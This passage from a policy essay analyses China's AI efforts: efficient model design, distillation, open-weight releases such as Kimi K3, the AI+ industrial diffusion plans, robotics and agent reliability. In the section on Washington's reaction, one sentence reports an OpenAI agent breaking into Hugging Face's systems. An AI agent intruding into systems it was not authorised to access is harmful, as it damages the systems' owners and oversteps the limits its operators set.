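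As a rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. With 50 billion active parameters, K3 would need about 100 billion operations per token. If it used all its parameters, it would need 5.6 trillion, about 56 times as many.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but not memory use, because the router might pick any expert and the system has to keep them all in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. Chinese labs therefore also rely on quantization, which stores parameters less precisely. At four bits, the same model would need 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot built an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to run at four bits, and Alibaba has pushed the same technique for its Qwen models. Chan notes that using too few bits makes a model worse.

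Labs have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this computation. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces it by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones, and Z.ai has adopted the method. Moonshot uses a hybrid design that can handle up to a million tokens.

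American labs use many of these techniques too, and would want cheaper models even with unlimited chips. Chan argues that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. That seems right, although it's hard to tell how much of this research would have happened without export controls.

Another way to save compute is distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large campaigns to distill their models, and Anthropic attributed some to Chinese labs including DeepSeek. Chan wants the US government to help American companies coordinate against such campaigns, though he warns that they are hard to tell apart from legitimate use.

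Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress. Chinese labs publish real innovations that American researchers recognise, and as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. In July, Chan added that Kimi K3 was too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. The published research is his best evidence. The narrow gap between the models is weaker evidence, because heavy distillation could also help produce it, and nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation contributed to each model.

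### Open models and their users abroad

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that Chinese labs first released their models openly because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also argues that most of these labs share much the same core strategy as OpenAI or Anthropic, which is to build the best model possible. The labs now have a financial reason to look abroad as well. Asia Society reports that text and general-assistant services earn little in China and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from other countries.

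The state mostly encourages an open-source strategy that companies chose for themselves. RAND researchers found that policymakers, like the firms, see open source as a way to catch up with American platforms by building a wider community of users. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society says its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. Open models also support the chip policy, since developers can adapt them to domestic hardware. Tao notes that an open-source project already lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems.

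Chan has good evidence that people abroad use these models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have built more derivative models on them than on American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has passed Meta's Llama in popularity. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because the model is fast, capable and cheap.

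But downloads don't measure use, because a developer can download a model many times without putting it into a product, and a closed model can have millions of users without being downloaded. Chan says American companies earn far more from their models. Distrust may also limit adoption. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, James Landay of Stanford warns organisations to be cautious about models whose data and development history they can't examine.

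### Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called it the best open-weight model. Chan said many people had expected China to need months, if not more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, but that a match "might be around the corner". He estimated that Chinese models offered about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost, which threatens companies that need high fees to pay for their data centres.

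Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, criticises Axios for announcing, on the basis of a single benchmark, that China had erased America's lead. Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote an estimate that running K3 well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Most users would have to rent it from a cloud company, which weakens Chan's point that people can run Chinese models on their own computers. According to Tao, CNBC was reporting by late November that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027.

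Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought Moonshot's K3 model showed the limits of chip controls, but that depends on which chips Moonshot used. Chan said many people outside China hadn't believed that models this large could be developed on Chinese hardware. But the White House official Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in violation of export controls. As of late July, neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly responded. If Kratsios is right, K3 is better evidence that the controls were poorly enforced than that they are useless.

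The release also started a debate about banning Chinese models in the United States. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*, links the debate to the models' growing use overseas. Thorbecke (2026), in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, reports that Silicon Valley largely opposed a crackdown, and argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else, including attackers, could still download the models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, as part of its defence when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems that month.

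In testimony three months earlier, Chan had suggested competing with Chinese open models by offering American ones. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have released some, but American labs have less commercial reason to give away their strongest work, so he proposed that Washington offer financial or other incentives. These might have to be large, because a lab that released its best model would lose some of the fees that pay for the next one.

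## How AI is meant to spread through industry, and whether it does

Cheap open models and a growing supply of domestic chips do little for China's economy until factories, hospitals and offices use them. The State Council's August 2025 AI+ document has no budget, so the council depends on ministries, local governments and firms to turn it into projects.

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this way of making policy "call-and-response". The leadership signals that a technology is a priority, and officials who support it can expect better reviews and faster promotion. Companies and investors then rush in, hoping for subsidies and profits. Sheehan's examples from after the 2017 AI plan include a branch of the Beijing police that spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people on security cameras,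 and a development zone in Nanjing that put 8 billion yuan into a venture capital fund for AI. He thinks many such projects are wasteful, but that a campaign can still be worthwhile overall if the technology has enough uses.

### From a ministry's plan to a factory

Shanghai announced its own "AI + Manufacturing" plan on 19 August 2025, according to China Daily's *Shanghai to enhance linkage between AI, manufacturing* (2025), a week before the State Council published its AI+ document. The industry ministry posted the national manufacturing plan on 7 January 2026. Several other bodies co-signed it, including the regulator of state-owned companies and the National Data Administration. The plan is available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

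By 2027, the ministries want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, alongside specialised models for every industrial sector. They also want 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses to spread across industry, in CSET's translation. They set out 21 measures in seven areas, ranging from factory upgrades to security and international cooperation, according to the Hunan provincial government. These targets are easier to count than the State Council's 70% penetration rate, but they are for tools rather than results, so the country could have its 1,000 agents without any factory saving money.

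Provinces then write their own plans. In June 2026 Jiangsu, a manufacturing province next to Shanghai, published 22 measures. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026) gives targets of around 100 agents and 100 datasets by 2027. Jiangsu alone would supply a tenth of the national target for agents and all of the national target for datasets. Either the national dataset target is easy to reach or Jiangsu is counting datasets more loosely. The province also promises an "AI + Manufacturing" diagnosis for every industrial firm above a certain size. A diagnosis can show a firm where AI might help, but the firm still has to pay for a system and make it work.

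Sheehan says that doing this requires either very good technical staff or a specialised startup to build the system for the firm. The Party can most easily push state-owned companies to adopt AI, but they aren't known for their technical talent. Many of them rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, as did local governments. Sheehan cites the ChinAI newsletter, which described that adoption a few months later as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

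A more recent figure looks better, but it applies only to China's showcase factories. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that industrial agents covered over 70% of business scenarios in "pioneer-level" smart factories. We can infer little from this about ordinary factories, and an agent could "cover" a scenario while people still did most of the work.

### Why Chan expects China to lead in robots

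Chan thinks China is strongest in embodied AI because it already makes most of what a robot needs. In *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems*, Chan (2025) explains how strength in one industry helps the next. A new industry can buy parts from existing suppliers and work with them to adapt those parts, and its customers may also be nearby. Know-how carries over too, so a company that makes inverters for solar plants can use what it knows in electric cars and trains. Parts that several industries buy get cheaper because factories make more of them.

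Chan's clearest example is batteries. Chinese firms learned to make lithium batteries in bulk for phones and laptops, which gave CATL and BYD a head start in batteries for electric cars. Demand from carmakers then gave battery makers more volume and experience. Robots also need batteries, electric motors, and sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Companies move between these industries too. For example, Xiaomi went from phones to cars, and the carmaker Li Auto moved into humanoid robots. Chan also points out a drawback of this system, which is that when one industry is weak, the government may support it in ways that hurt the others, as it did when it pushed carmakers to switch from foreign chips to domestic ones.

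China's factories are also the largest market for robots, and Chan said in the June Brookings episode that using robots there produces data for improving them. For example, the makers of a robot that moves parts from a bin onto an assembly line first train it on demonstrations by human operators in special labs that some Chinese local governments have helped set up. Once installed in a factory, the robot records camera images, its movements and whether each attempt succeeded. If it drops a part and a worker steps in, the correction becomes data too. Engineers retrain the model on these records, test the new version and install it on every robot of that type. The robots then fail less often and need less supervision, so more factories find them worth buying. Those factories have different parts and lighting, which gives the engineers more varied data.

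This loop could stall in several places. It can't start until the robots are useful enough to buy, unless someone subsidises them. A robot that does the same job for a thousand hours produces a lot of data but little that is new. And a factory owner may not want to share recordings with a supplier that also works for competitors.

The output figures don't show how far the loop has got. Chan told the House committee in April that Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, had announced that it made over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, but he gave no figure for how many do productive work. A humanoid in a university laboratory or a showroom counts the same as one on an assembly line. Chan described the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO as "experimenting" with humanoids on their lines, which suggests that factory use was still at the trial stage.

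China has a much larger lead in factory robots of all kinds. It had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Many of these are presumably conventional arms that repeat programmed movements. The robot count is good evidence that Chinese manufacturers will pay for automation, but it doesn't show that their factories use much AI.

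Chan concedes that American firms lead in the software. He told Congress that people in the industry widely regard Waymo and Tesla as the global leaders in self-driving technology, and that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind make the best robot models. But he thinks American firms may struggle to produce robots at China's scale. If robots mostly fail because their models aren't good enough, building more of them won't help much until the data from using them improves the models. China's advantage in data is still mostly a prediction, unlike its well-established advantage in manufacturing.

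### Agents that are right 90% of the time

Software agents have to be reliable, though they don't need a robot supply chain. Chan (2025), in *AI agents and the 90% problem*, separates binary tasks, which an agent either completes or doesn't, such as booking a flight, from tasks where partial success still saves a person time, such as building a website or drafting a contract. In December 2025 the best models completed 63% of the basic computer tasks in the OSWorld test and about 90% of the tasks in a test of fixing telecom customers' problems.

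Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step booking about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such bookings, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. The reliability required also depends on how much harm a failure could do, so a self-driving car has to be far more reliable than an agent that orders dinner.

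Chan says that when an agent gets 90% of tasks right, checking and redoing its work takes more effort than doing the task yourself. Most of that effort must be checking, since only one task in ten needs redoing. An agent whose mistakes are easy to spot could therefore be useful well before it is reliable. In late 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a phone with ZTE whose agent can operate other apps. It asks the user to confirm any purchase or booking, so the user can easily catch a wrong flight before it is booked.

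Agents have improved a great deal in the year since, so the two test scores no longer show that agents are too unreliable for everyday errands. Chan's distinction still matters, because a better score helps with a binary task only once the agent meets that task's standard. According to official data, China's average daily token use rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, an increase that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) links to the rise of agents. But agents also use tokens when they fail and try again, so this growth can't show how reliable they have become.

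Agents face problems of access as well as reliability. WeChat, Alipay and the shopping app Pinduoduo soon blocked ByteDance's agent, and Chan suspected that their owners didn't want a rival's agent controlling the apps. Huawei asks each app developer for permission, which is slower, and at the time it had permission from neither WeChat nor Alipay. In March 2026 Tencent, which owns WeChat, launched its own way for users to reach an agent inside the app, Fortune (2026) reported. ByteDance's phone also set off a dispute over privacy and security, which Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, expects to hold lessons for other countries.

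Chan thought Chinese companies were releasing phone agents faster than American ones. Apple had held its agent features back because of their error rate. Chan said the faster rollout might give China an edge or might put users off with a buggy product.

### Does China lead in adoption?

Some American experts think China is already ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its economy. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said so at a training event for congressional staff run by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, and credited China's digital economy, manufacturing and commitment to robotics. CSIS is less sure because the results of three surveys all differ.

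| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | organisations "using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

These surveys measured different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A company can count as using generative AI if only a few employees use it, so a country could lead on the SAS measure and trail on Microsoft's. SAS also found that American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. CSIS gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how much a difference of a few points means.

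In another McKinsey result, overall use of AI at work was about the same in Greater China and North America, though CSIS reports it as a Chinese advantage. CSIS cites the 25% of respondents in Greater China who regularly used AI for work, against 15% in North America. These figures appear to cover only people who used AI for work and not privately. A further 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America used it for both, which brings the totals to exactly the 56% and 57% in the table.

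Microsoft's percentages would mean about 150 million AI users in China and 58 million in the United States. China's lead in total users could matter to a company that learns from its users' data. The share of people using AI is more relevant to the effect on output per person, and the United States was well ahead on that measure.

The 2026 figures show rapid growth in China but include no comparison with the United States. Fortune reported that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February. That is two-thirds of the total that Microsoft's November estimate implied for all AI apps in China, so either use grew very fast that winter or Microsoft's estimate was low.

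None of this shows that China leads in diffusion overall, and Chan doesn't clearly claim that it does. China is ahead in factory robots, but the United States may well be ahead in offices. Chan told Congress that American startups and enterprises were "driving diffusion and adoption of AI across the economy". In June he added that the United States is strong in business software because its companies are used to paying for it. CSIS says China's relatively low adoption of cloud computing makes it harder to roll out and upgrade software there.

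### Why the plan might fail

A week after the State Council released its document, Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicted that the plan would fall short. (The title overstates the target.) Singer, also at Carnegie, compares AI+ with Internet+. In the mid-2010s China had plenty of venture capital, and mobile payments and delivery apps already worked, so companies mainly needed money to find users. AI takes longer to put in place. A hospital, for example, needs months or years to fit it to medical workflows, existing systems and regulations, and that work needs funding. Yet venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and Singer doubts that indebted local governments can make up the difference.

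Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. In the database he uses, private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and 2025 was on course to match 2024. Singer's data show another steep drop instead, but both put investment far below its peak. Sheehan adds that government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, partly because local governments were earning less from land sales. He also thinks investors lost trust in the government after years of erratic policy and are slower to follow its lead.

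Chan also argues that AI+ could work. Richer places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong still have money, and AI+ would start there anyway. Startups there work close to the factories that might use their products. The plan also gives officials political cover to experiment, which costs little. Judges may read it as a reason to let AI companies train on copyrighted works, and the National Data Administration could release useful public datasets.

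Sheehan leans towards the pessimistic case. He expects a plan like this to have most of its effect within about two years, or by the summer of 2027. He thinks China might still spread AI widely over five to ten years, perhaps even faster than the United States, but he would credit an economic recovery, easier technology and persistent entrepreneurs rather than AI+. Chan could still be right about what Beijing wants even if AI+ fails.

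Money was still a problem in early 2026. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the think tank MERICS, Arcesati says that cash-strapped local governments were joining in while many Chinese AI companies struggled to make a profit. She also doubts that rigid government agencies and state-owned companies are ready to reorganise around AI.

Chan agrees that capital is scarce, but in his testimony he gives the shortage as one reason Chinese companies concentrate on adoption. He also mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund with embodied AI as a key target. That is 16 times the private investment Sheehan counted for 2024, although the fund isn't only for AI and won't spend the money in one year. In an interview with the newsletter aiproem, Chan described the state's role as a mix of industrial policy and private experimentation, not pure command from the top. If he is right,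 weak local budgets would slow the plan without stopping it. But Singer's point about patient funding still applies, because private firms also need money for projects that take years to pay off.

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer worries that local governments will waste money on competing projects if they don't coordinate. He is more concerned that AI could spread quickly and take jobs from new graduates in a country where youth unemployment was already above 17%. The State Council devoted a single sentence to asking for assessments of the risk to employment. Sheehan notes that taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against Baidu's robotaxis.

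### Three meanings of winning

A week after he testified, Chan published a newsletter post about what winning in AI would mean. According to a summary in Personal Learnings' *High Capacity*, he distinguishes three meanings: having the best models, having the strongest stack, and using AI to benefit ordinary Americans. Chan thinks the third matters most and gets the least attention.

The spread of AI through industry is harder to measure than the quality of models, which tests can rank, or the supply of chips and power plants, which analysts can count. Opinion polls are an easy but unreliable substitute for measuring benefits, because people can be hopeful about a technology that has done nothing for them yet, or dislike one that has made their medicines cheaper. In testimony to Congress, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, cited a poll in which 88% of people in China expected AI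 to bring more benefits than drawbacks. In the United States, 42% expected more drawbacks.

Arcesati suggests looking at output per worker in each industry, which she thinks would be more informative than the number of robots. This would be a much better test of whether AI+ works, but it isn't enough for Chan's third meaning, because a factory can raise its output per worker by dismissing half its staff. We would also need to know what happened to those workers' pay and jobs, and whether customers got lower prices or better services. Jiangsu could collect some of this during its diagnoses by recording each firm's output, staff and wages before the firm adopts AI and again a few years later, then comparing the results with those of similar firms that waited.
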